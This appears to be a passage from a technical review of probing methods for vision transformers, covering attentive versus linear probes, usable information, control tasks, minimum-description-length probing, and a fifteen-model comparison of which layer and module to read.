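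### Why averaging hides a single token

Dukler and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why attention should read a layer better than a linear classifier on pooled tokens. It concerns datasets in which a single token per image carries the answer. Each image $i$ has $T$ tokens of $d$ numbers and a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The dataset is *token-separable* if one direction $w$ of length 1, one offset $b$ and one margin $c > 0$ exist such that every image has some token $x_i^{j_i}$ with

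$$y_i\left(\langle x_i^{j_i}, w\rangle + b\right) \ge c.$$

The direction is the same for every image, but the informative token can be at any position. The theorem assumes that this token has length 1 and that the other tokens are random noise of about the same length, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution of variance $1/d$.

It then makes two claims. If the margin is large enough, there is a cross-attention classifier that labels the whole dataset correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$. And any fixed linear classifier on the sum of the tokens fails to separate the dataset with probability at least

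$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{s}{s^2+1}\,e^{-s^2/2}, \qquad s = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{T-1}}.$$

ViT-B/16, for example, has 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. With an offset of zero and a margin of 0.9 on every image, the informative token scores $+0.9$ along $w$ on a positive image and $-0.9$ on a negative one. Each noise token scores about zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so a single one has little effect. The sum of all 195, however, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{195/768} \approx 0.50$. The signal of 0.9 is then about 1.8 standard deviations of the noise, and the noise flips the sign of the total on 3.7% of images. Averaging instead of summing gives the same error rate, because it divides both signal and noise by 196.

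The proof of the positive claim constructs the attention classifier directly. As in the previous section, the query and its matrices reduce to one vector, which the proof chooses to point along $w$ with length $t$. With $t = 10$, the informative token on a positive image gets about 97% of the softmax weight, because its term in the softmax, $e^{9}$, is about forty times the total for the 195 noise tokens. The pooled score is then about 0.88. On a negative image, the informative token points away from the query and gets almost no weight, so attention spreads over the noise tokens and the pooled score is close to zero. A threshold of $c/4$, here 0.225, separates the two cases.

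The negative claim covers only a rule fixed before the noise is drawn, whereas a real probe is fitted to its training images, noise included. A linear rule on 768 numbers can separate almost any 769 images perfectly, whatever their labels, so a trained probe could well separate a small dataset on which, by the theorem, a fixed rule would probably fail. Training cannot anticipate the noise in new images, so the 3.7% in the example is better understood as an error rate on test images. The claim also covers only summed tokens. Dukler and colleagues introduce the theorem as showing an advantage even over a linear layer on all the tokens concatenated, but the proof does not treat that case.

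The assumptions are demanding too. For a two-class dataset as large as the Aircraft training set and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem needs a margin of at least 0.86, and the largest possible margin is 1. The theorem also assumes that the other tokens are independent noise, but in a real image attention has mixed them over many blocks. Experiments are needed to show whether the mechanism the theorem isolates matters.

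*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) compares several ways of reading one frozen SigLIP network (an image–text model similar to CLIP). Each image showed a small coloured shape on a white canvas among 10 to 50 distractors, and the task was to identify the target's colour and shape together, which gives six classes. Some distractors had the right colour and others the right shape, but only the target had both. All the readers used the last-layer patch tokens, except for a baseline that used the network's own summary vector, and all passed their output to the same kind of small nonlinear classifier.

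When the target appeared alone, readers that used one global vector were nearly perfect. Among distractors, they reached at most 3.5% on a strict test that pairs each image with an edited version whose label differs, where guessing gets 2.8%. A single learned query reached 93.5%, and averaging only the tokens annotated as the target reached 99.3%. The nonlinear classifier did not fix the global vectors' failure among distractors, which fits the MLP's poor results on Aircraft. A better classifier may not recover a detail that pooling has obscured.

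The task was built to make averaging fail, so the size of the gap does not carry over to ordinary photographs. On questions about the colour of one of several similar objects in real images, a query derived from the question got 17% of pairs right, and global vectors got about 4%. Even using the annotated region got only 33%, so much of the difficulty on those images did not come from the pooling.

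### Information that a given reader can use

The linear probe on MAE improves by 22 points between blocks 6 and 12, although by the data processing inequality block 12 cannot contain more information about the label than block 6. Mutual information includes everything a decoder with unlimited computing power could extract from the features, but a linear probe can only compute linear functions of them.

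A definition that takes the reader into account comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average log-loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest it can reach without seeing $X$. The *usable information* is the difference:

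$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

For 100 equally common aircraft variants, the best predictor given no input has a loss of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. If the best linear probe on some layer has a loss of 2 bits, that layer holds 4.6 bits of information about the variant that linear probes can use. If the predictor family $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this difference in loss becomes ordinary mutual information.

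When the family of probes is restricted, computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing until someone else does. *Data Checklist* (2024) stresses that this does not violate the data processing inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. Similarly, a network's early blocks can make information easier for a linear probe to use, and a late block can make some of it harder to use again, so a profile across layers can rise and then fall.

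A layer profile is therefore a curve of usable information for one family of probes, with accuracy standing in for log-loss. This also explains much of the disagreement between probes. The attentive family includes the linear probe on averaged tokens as a special case, so with unlimited training data its curve could never fall below the linear probe's. The gap between the two curves varies from layer to layer, so the peak can move. With limited data, the attentive probe can even do worse than the linear one. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information get less reliable as the family gets richer, and on Stanford Dogs the linear probe did as well as cross-attention (5.3% error against 5.4%).

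### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A weak probe can miss what a layer holds, and a stronger one may find it. The objection is that a strong enough probe will solve the task from any layer that has not destroyed the input, so its success reflects what the probe itself has learned. Language-model researchers have argued about this for years, mostly using part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

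Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a result comes from the probe. A *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it appears. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it was much better at memorising tags but barely more accurate on the real task.

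Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer rely on it to guess the tag.

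A control of this kind would be useful in a vision profile, but what the probe memorises in training has to recur at test time. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffles the labels across images for a vision-language model, and reports a control accuracy of 4.7% on the model's visual features for Stanford Dogs. If the labels were shuffled image by image and the test images were new, any probe would score near chance, because nothing it had memorised would apply to them. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words come back at test time. The closest equivalent for images would be to sort the 100 aircraft variants into random groups and have the probe predict the group. If a layer did as well on random groups as on real ones, such as manufacturers, its probe would be recognising single variants and memorising which group each belongs to.

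*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite view. It argues that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, researchers should always use the best probe available, because any probe gives a lower bound and a better probe gives a tighter one. It also rejects the choice between "the layer encodes it" and "the probe learned it". The paper accepts the awkward consequence that a network's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information as the sentence, and concludes that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

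Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction is valid in information theory, and that control tasks have the same errors as the controls Pimentel and colleagues proposed instead, up to irrelevant terms. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on a control task may come partly from the layer, because a random tag is still a function of the word, and the representation contains the word.

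Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound, but their rule is the wrong one for locating features by depth. With ever stronger probes and enough data to train them, a profile would approach the mutual information between each layer and the label. That never rises with depth, so no layer would score higher than the raw pixels. The MAE table already shows some of this flattening, with block 6 trailing block 12 by 22 points for the linear probe and by 6 for the attentive one. Locating features therefore requires fixing a family of probes and stating which one was used.

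That leaves the question of whether attentive probes are strong enough to do the network's work for it. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* has several results that suggest they are not, all on ImageNet with the last layer of the MAE ViT-B:

- A linear classifier on the plain average of the patch tokens got 66.7%. Adding one query, which is 769 more trainable numbers on top of 769,000, raised this to 71.7%.
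- An attentive probe with about 200,000 parameters, roughly a quarter of the linear probe's number, got 70.3%.
- Much heavier readers, including a complete transformer block, were mostly only marginally better than light ones.

Accuracy levels off with probe size once the probe can choose which tokens to read. If the probe were computing the features itself, a larger one should keep improving. The queries that contribute most to accuracy also tend to attend to the object, as expected if the probe selects features that are already there.

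How much a better probe helps still depends on the network. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, found that DINOv2 is best probed through its CLS token, while MAE benefits from a probe that learns an order in which to read the patches. The choice of probe can therefore change how networks rank. On ImageNet, BYOL, a self-supervised convolutional network, beats the MAE ViT-B by 74.3% to 67.7% with linear probes, but MAE leads by 75.6% to 75.1% with attentive probes. The probe matters less in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of how text and vision-language models track rotation. It reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy, but accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and then fell. Each of those probes read a single vector, so there was no pooling to improve.

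### Counting the effort as well as the score

Accuracy ignores how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace it with a length in bits. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a layer's activations, but only the sender has the labels. How many bits must the sender transmit? In their *online code*, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in steps that roughly double until all the labels are across. With $K$ classes and the examples divided into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the total is

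$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \; \sum_{n \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_n \mid x_n)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of examples in the first block and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$. A layer with a clear pattern lets the probe predict well from few examples, and the code is short. A *variational code* counts the cost of the probe's weights directly, and the two methods agreed.

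The table shows their results for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, with a large MLP as the probe. Layer 0 is the word embedding, which doesn't yet include context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

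At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Layers 1 and 2 differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and which was more accurate depended on the random seed. Their code lengths differed by a fifth, and the order was the same for every seed.

Layer profiles would benefit from that stability. Blocks 9, 10 and 12 of the MAE network are within half a point of each other under the attentive probe, so accuracy can hardly rank them. Code length might do so by showing which block the probe learns from fastest. This would take little extra compute. The training subsets for the online code add up to about one full pass over the dataset, so once the activations are on disk, measuring code length roughly doubles the compute for training each probe. Small vision datasets would need larger initial subsets, because 0.1%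 of the Aircraft training set is seven images for 100 classes.

Code length also separates a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embedding with random ones, and probes on it still tagged 95.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.8% for the trained first layer in the same setup. The code for the untrained layer was about 50% longer (294 kilobits compared with 192).

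### Readable information that the network does not use

Even if the right probe, with proper controls, finds aircraft variants at block 15, the network may not use them there. A probe trains on labels that the network may never have seen, and it can pick up any pattern in the activations that correlates with them. The residual stream is likely to contain patterns the network doesn't use, because each block adds to a running sum and whatever later blocks leave alone stays in it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites 2021 work on language models by Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that probes can reach high accuracy on properties that the model does not need for its task.

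An adapter only needs the information to be readable, so someone who just wants to classify aircraft can ignore this. It matters for claims about how the network works, such as the claim that the middle blocks recognize shapes. To test such a claim, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the effect.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports such a test on a vision transformer, with probes that estimate distance from the camera at thirteen layers. Removing the direction the probe reads raised the depth error by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction raised it by less than 1%. This shows that depth is concentrated in a few directions. But the test measured error in the estimated depth, not in the network's own output, so it gives little evidence about whether the network relies on those directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a related objection in its subtitle, that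 ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test". The same information may survive along other directions, where a newly trained probe could find it.

A more direct test is to alter the activations and measure the model's own answers. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does this with vision-language models that answer questions about diagrams, replacing the activations at positions where probes did well with their average over the dataset. Accuracy fell in all four models for questions about node colour, node shape and edge colour, so the models were using those activations. For some other features, the models were already answering close to chance, so the test could not show whether they used the activations.

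Models can respond differently to intervention even when the probes agree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. In both, probes could read spatial information from a central layer. Intervening along a single direction changed Chameleon-7B's behaviour as intended, but in BAGEL's image-understanding pathway, intervening along one direction or sixteen had no selective effect. The paper attributes this to the information in BAGEL being entangled with the model's general capacity, so removing it damages everything at once.

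## Layers and modules compared across fifteen vision models

The InCA experiment used activations from thirteen points in the upper half of a few networks. In November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues searched much more widely, using linear probes, which are simpler than InCA's adapters. They fitted a probe to the output of each of the eight modules in every block of fifteen pretrained vision transformers. The networks range from 22 million to 7 billion parameters and include three supervised ViTs, four DINOv2 models, four DINOv3 models and four AIMv2 models.

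The 18 datasets include several that InCA also used (Aircraft, Pets, Flowers, textures and EuroSAT), ordinary object photographs such as CIFAR-10, and three corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Five more come from DomainNet and show the same 345 classes in different styles, namely clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The last two are iWildCam, which has camera-trap photographs of animals, and RxRx1, which has microscope images of cells.

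The fifteen networks have 340 blocks in total, which gives 2,720 reading points. Each point has a score on the 18 datasets and on 15 corrupted test sets described below, for a total of 89,760 evaluations.

At each point, the program averages the patch tokens, leaving out the CLS token. It rescales every feature to mean zero and variance one, then fits a logistic regression with the same penalty strength throughout. It applies no random augmentation to the images, so the features and the fit are the same on every run.

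### Three kinds of gain

The baseline is the usual choice, the residual stream after the last block. If $\mathrm{acc}(\ell, m)$ is the test accuracy at relative depth $\ell$ and module $m$, the gain at that point is

$$g(\ell, m) = \mathrm{acc}(\ell, m) - \mathrm{acc}(100, \mathrm{RC2}).$$

Odonnat and colleagues then take the largest gain over three sets of points:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\, g(\ell, \mathrm{RC2}), \qquad G_{\text{module}} = \max_{m}\, g(100, m), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell, m}\, g(\ell, m).$$

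The layer gain comes from moving down the residual stream, as most previous layer profiles do. The module gain comes from staying in the last block and reading a different operation. The joint gain comes from allowing both changes. None of the three gains can be negative, because each set of candidates includes the baseline.

Across the 270 network-dataset pairs, joint gains reach about 10 points. By definition, the joint gain is always at least as large as the layer gain and the module gain. More surprisingly, module gains tend to be larger than layer gains, so for these networks, choosing the right operation inside the last block usually helps more than choosing the right block.

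One module accounts for most of this. The table shows how often each module supplied the best of all the reading points.

| Module | Share of the 270 pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Feedforward activation (Act) | 64.8 |
| Second normalization (LN2) | 9.3 |
| Attention | 7.4 |
| First normalization (LN1) | 6.3 |
| Residual stream after the block (RC2) | 5.9 |
| Residual stream after attention (RC1) | 3.7 |
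| Narrowing linear map (FC2) | 2.2 |
| Widening linear map (FC1) | 0.4 |

### Reading the last activation without a search

Finding the best point requires searching every layer and module, so Odonnat and colleagues also tested always reading the feedforward activation in the last block. This fixed rule beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 pairs and recovered 41.9% of the joint gain on average. The best residual-stream layer, which takes a search to find, recovered 31.9%, and the best activation layer recovered 78.1%.

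The paper's main comparison uses the Large network from each family, where the rule helps all four on average. Results for the other sizes are more mixed. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the 18 datasets.

| Network | Last residual stream (%) | Last activation (%) | Best point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 61.8 | 55.2 | 65.2 |
| ViT-L | 66.0 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| ViT-H | 60.4 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
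| DINOv2-S | 70.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| DINOv2-B | 74.8 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 79.5 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| DINOv3-S | 71.0 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| DINOv3-B | 76.6 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| DINOv3-L | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| DINOv3-7B | 83.9 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| AIMv2-L | 79.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| AIMv2-H | 80.6 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
| AIMv2-1B | 81.5 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
| AIMv2-3B | 82.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 |

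The rule lowers average accuracy on four of the fifteen networks, including three of the four DINOv3 models. On ViT-B, the drop is 6.6 points. Activations in ViT-B's middle blocks often give higher accuracy than the baseline, but accuracy drops sharply in the last block.

Averaged over all fifteen networks, the last activation adds 0.3 points and the best point adds 2.2, so the rule captures about an eighth of the available gain in raw accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the published average recovery of 41.9%, unless that average counts a loss as zero recovery. Someone using the rule could hope for something like the published figure only by also checking the usual baseline and keeping the better of the two. Without ViT-B, the rule's average gain rises to 0.8 points.

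The rule needs no search, but it makes the probe larger. For the 345 classes of DomainNet, a probe on ViT-L's residual stream has about 354,000 parameters, and one on the activation, which is four times as wide, has about 1.4 million.

### Quickdraw and Aircraft on four networks

Quickdraw, the doodle part of DomainNet, has 138,000 training images and 34,500 test images. The table shows test accuracy for the four Large networks, each with 24 blocks and therefore 192 reading points.

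| Network | Last residual stream (%) | Last FC1 (%) | Last activation (%) | Best of 192 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 43.5 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 47.6 |
| DINOv2-L | 59.6 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| DINOv3-L | 61.0 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| AIMv2-L | 60.7 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 67.6 |

The last activation beats the baseline on every network but always gives less than half of the available gain. Getting the rest requires an earlier block, even for DINOv3, whose accuracy on ImageNet rises smoothly to the last layer in its developers' own profile. The shape of a network's profile on ImageNet therefore poorly predicts its shape on doodles.

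Results on Aircraft are less uniform. On AIMv2-L, the last activation is the best of all 192 points, at 77.9% against a baseline of 74.1%. On DINOv3-L, the last activation gets 77.1%, below the baseline's 78.9%, while the best point gets 83.0%. On the larger AIMv2-3B, the last activation gets 80.8% and the best point 83.2%, so the best point can also change with size within a family. The best point for this one task differs between networks, whereas Dukler and colleagues proposed that a task's best region is about the same in every network. However, the two studies used different readers.

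### What a linear probe can gain inside one block

Some of these module comparisons could hardly have come out any other way, and a little algebra shows which. Let $u_i$ be the output of LN2 for patch $i$, with $\bar{u}$ the average over the $n$ patches. FC1 is a linear map with a constant, so averaging its outputs gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (W_1 u_i + b_1) = W_1 \bar{u} + b_1.$$

A linear probe on this average is then a linear probe on $\bar{u}$ with different weights. FC1 has four times as many numbers as LN2, but a linear probe can get nothing from FC1 that it can't get from LN2. FC2 is a linear map of the activation, so by the same argument a linear probe can get nothing from FC2 that it can't get from the activation.

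The activation function $\sigma$ is different, because it acts on each patch before the averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma(W_1 u_i + b_1) \;\neq\; \sigma(W_1 \bar{u} + b_1).$$

Suppose one FC1 feature has the values 1 and −1 on the two patches of one image, and 0 and 0 on the two patches of another. The feature averages zero in both images, so a probe on the FC1 averages cannot use it to distinguish them. The usual activation function, GELU, turns 1 into 0.84, −1 into −0.16 and 0 into 0. After the activation, the averages are 0.34 and 0, so a probe can distinguish the images. The activation preserves some information about a feature that is strong on a few patches, much as an attentive probe does, while averaging the residual stream can lose it.

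This bears on the most obvious objection to the result. A probe with four times as many inputs has more freedom, so the activation might win through width alone. Odonnat and colleagues used FC1 as a control, because it is as wide as the activation. On the four Large networks, accuracies averaged over the 18 datasets were:

| Network | Last residual stream (%) | Last FC1 (%) | Last activation (%) |
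|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2-L | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3-L | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2-L | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

FC1 does worse than the narrower baseline on all four, and Odonnat and colleagues conclude that width alone cannot explain the activation's advantage. The control does show that adding probe weights is not enough. But by the algebra above, FC1's average has 4,096 columns in ViT-L and only 1,024 independent numbers, the same as LN2's, so the control doesn't test whether more independent numbers would help.

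Wei, Yang and Qi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. An affine map that keeps distinct inputs distinct leaves linear separability unchanged, and they derive conditions under which activations such as GELU can improve it.

A stronger control would widen the residual stream with a random nonlinear map. *RanPAC* (2023), a method for learning tasks sequentially on a frozen network, similarly projects a ViT-B/16's output features onto many random directions and applies a nonlinear function, which makes the classes easier to separate. If a random expansion, applied to each patch before averaging, performed as well as the trained activation, the gain would come from the nonlinearity rather than from what the feedforward network learned. Neither Odonnat paper reports this test.

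Odonnat and colleagues also cite an older control for width. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) joined a convolutional network's last-layer features to those of one other layer, chosen for each task by test accuracy. This raised average accuracy by 3.5% over 19 small tasks. A control of the same width used last-layer features from a second network, trained from a different random start, and fell about 1% short. Intermediate layers therefore helped beyond the added width, but this experiment joined layers together, while the activation result comes from a single module.

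### Gains on harder tasks

Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's *transfer difficulty* as the baseline probe's average error over all fifteen networks. Across the 18 datasets, the joint gain rises with difficulty (the Spearman correlation is 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). Averaged over the four Large networks, the joint gain is 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on Quickdraw.

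Part of this trend is arithmetic, because the baseline's accuracy goes into both quantities and a dataset with a baseline of 99.6% cannot gain more than 0.4 points. The share of errors removed does not have this ceiling. On DINOv2-L, the best point removes 38% of the baseline's errors on EuroSAT (the error rate falls from 2.6% to 1.6%), 21% on Quickdraw and 6% on RxRx1, the hardest dataset. By this measure the trend disappears, at least for that network.

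Difficulty is also a loose stand-in for distance from the pretraining data. RxRx1 has 1,139 classes and baseline accuracies of only a few percent, and such a task would be hard for many reasons. Evci and colleagues handled this better by taking the accuracy of a linear probe on the pretrained network and subtracting that of a network trained from scratch on the task. A task that is hard for both then doesn't count as distant. The gain from adding an intermediate layer had a Spearman correlation of −0.75 with this measure, so more distant tasks tended to gain more. The probe's accuracy still appears in both quantities, which could explain part of the correlation, but this 2022 result points the same way with a different kind of network and small tasks.

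In a second experiment, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five types of corruption (contrast, Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and speckle noise) at three levels of severity. As severity increased, the joint gain rose and the best depth moved earlier. The classes and training images stayed the same, so these changes must come from the corruption. Some of the larger gain may arise because accuracy falls as corruption gets worse, which leaves more room for improvement, but this can't explain why the best depth moves.

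This design tests something somewhat different from transfer, though, because the probe never trains on corrupted images. A layer scores well if corruption changes its features little. In the 18-dataset comparison, the probes for the three corrupted datasets train on corrupted images and can adjust to them. An intermediate layer may therefore do well on the first test because its features are stable, and on the second because they hold more usable information.

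### Gains after longer pretraining

The gains are smaller for families with more pretraining. Odonnat and colleagues measure pretraining by the number of visual tokens a network processed. For DINOv2, each image yields two large crops of 256 patches each, eight small crops of 49 patches each, and ten CLS tokens, or 914 tokens. Training on 1.92 billion images therefore involves about 1.75 trillion tokens.

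| Family | Images seen (billions) | Tokens seen (trillions) | Errors removed by the best point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1.3 | 0.25 | 15.7 |
| DINOv2 | 1.9 | 1.75 | 12.1 |
| AIMv2 | 12.3 | 3.15 | 10.8 |
| DINOv3 | 4.1 | 3.90 | 7.6 |

Across the four families, the remaining gain falls steadily as the number of pretraining tokens rises, but not as the number of images rises. AIMv2 saw three times as many images as DINOv3 and has the larger remaining gain. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that a network with more pretraining has probably seen images like those in the new task, which leaves less to recover. The figures are compatible with this but can't establish it, because there are only four families and they differ in training objective and data as well as in scale. The smaller DINO networks also learned by copying the largest one.

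Network size seems to matter little. Within each family, a statistical test found no significant difference in joint gain between sizes, though with only three or four sizes it could have missed a small effect.

### The test images choose the best point

The joint gain is inflated by luck because it is the best of 96 to 320 test scores. Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge this and call these quantities upper bounds that need access to the test results. If all 192 locations in a Large network were equally good and their scores independent, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.7 standard errors on average, compared with about two for InCA's 26 adapters. On the textures dataset, which has 1,880 test images, 2.7 standard errors is about 2.4 percentage points for DINOv2-L, twice the measured gain of 1.2. The real effect is smaller because the scores are correlated, but gains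 of a point or so on the small datasets deserve little weight.

On Quickdraw, the same calculation gives at most 0.7 points, compared with a gain of 8.4 points on DINOv2-L. The five hardest datasets all have more than 10,000 test images, and the small test sets mostly belong to easier datasets. Selection therefore inflates gains more on the easy datasets, so it can't be why gains rise with difficulty. The study doesn't show how much of the joint gain a user would get by choosing the point on validation data, as Dukler and colleagues did for their adapters. The best-layer recovery figures of 31.9% and 78.1% also depend on test results.

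The fixed rule's result is much less likely to be due to luck. Odonnat and colleagues did pick the module and depth after seeing the results, but they applied that single choice to 270 pairs.

### The baseline without a CLS token

AIMv2 has no CLS token, so Odonnat and colleagues averaged patch tokens on every network for consistency. But supervised ViTs are trained with a loss on the CLS token alone, which doesn't require the average of the last layer's patch tokens to be a good summary. The baseline may therefore be weak for reasons largely unrelated to depth.

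The last-layer baseline gets 98.3% on Flowers with the supervised ViT-B but only 89.9% with the larger ViT-L, where using the best point in the network adds 5.4 percentage points. Dukler and colleagues used cross-attention adapters on a ViT-L/16 pretrained on the same labels, and gained only 0.1 points on each of Flowers and Pets by leaving the last layer. With linear probes on averaged patches, the gain on Pets is 4.8 points. The two methods agree much better on Aircraft, with gains of 5.0 and 6.2 points. The last layer of ViT-L apparently still holds what is needed to identify flowers and pets, but averaging the patches hides it, whereas on Aircraft leaving the last layer helps with either method.

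An earlier study by the same group probed a ViT-B through its CLS token, which allows a rough check on the choice of token. On eight of the nine datasets the studies share, averaged patches at the last layer beat the CLS token at its best layer, with a gap of 5.4 points on CIFAR-100. The studies process images differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no evidence that dropping the CLS token weakened the baseline on this network.

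### From "primary cause" to "observational"

That earlier study appeared in March 2026. Odonnat and colleagues used a single supervised ViT-B on eleven datasets, and concluded that distribution shift between the pretraining data and the new task is the primary cause of the last layers' poorer performance. They also compared the modules, taking each one's best layer:

| Dataset | Residual stream, RC2 (%) | LN2 (%) | Activation (%) | FC2 (%) |
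|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 78.0 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.8 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 58.0 |
| Sketch | 33.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 28.5 |

The activation was best on seven of the eleven datasets, all corrupted images or DomainNet drawings, and far behind on Flowers, CIFAR-10 and Pets. They advised reading the activation in a middle block under strong shift, and LN2 when the shift is hard to judge. The November study's advice to read the last activation would have failed on this network.

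On CIFAR-10, a linear probe got 90.0% on FC2 and 85.3% on the activation. FC2 is a linear map of the activation, so a linear probe on the activation could in principle do anything that a probe on FC2 can. The activation's lower score must come from how the probe was fitted, perhaps from a fixed penalty or an optimizer that stopped early, and not from missing information. The November study rescaled every feature before fitting, which may be one reason the activation does better there on easy datasets.

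In the March paper, Odonnat and colleagues based their claim about cause mainly on probes made before and after fine-tuning. The last layer was best on every dataset only after fine-tuning. They treated the fine-tuned network as the case without shift. They had no direct measure of shift, so they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, from 99.2% on Flowers to 89.6% on speckle noise.

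However, fine-tuning trains the network on the new images and also trains the last layer on the new labels. Training on the labels would favour the last layer even if the images had been familiar from the start. To isolate the effect of shift, an experiment could continue the original pretraining on the new images, without the task's labels, and then probe again. The ordering by accuracy is also weak evidence, because speckle noise destroys detail, and a network could score poorly on such images however familiar they were.

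By November, Odonnat and colleagues had kept the before-and-after experiment but softened the conclusion. They describe their findings as "observational, not causal" and list differences in architecture, training objective and data quality as confounders. The change seems right. The corruption experiment supports a causal claim, since the experimenters set the severity themselves, but only about a shift between the probe's training and test images. The claim that distance from the pretraining data lowers the last layer's score on a new task rests on comparisons between datasets that differ in many other ways.

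### The disagreement with Skean and colleagues

Evidence from 2025 seemed to favour the last layer for most vision transformers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) mainly studied language models, where some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every one of 32 text tasks. They also probed five vision models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy kept rising toward the last layers in the supervised ViT, DINOv2, MAE and BEiT, which learns from masked patches. It peaked in the middle only in AIM, the predecessor of AIMv2 and the only one of the five trained autoregressively.

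They tied this to a measure of how spread out a layer's vectors are. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of the vectors along their principal directions, with $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, the *matrix-based entropy* is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is zero when all the vectors lie along one direction, and $\log k$ when they spread evenly over $k$ directions. In AIM and in autoregressive language models, entropy dipped in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes the dip and the accompanying peak in accuracy.

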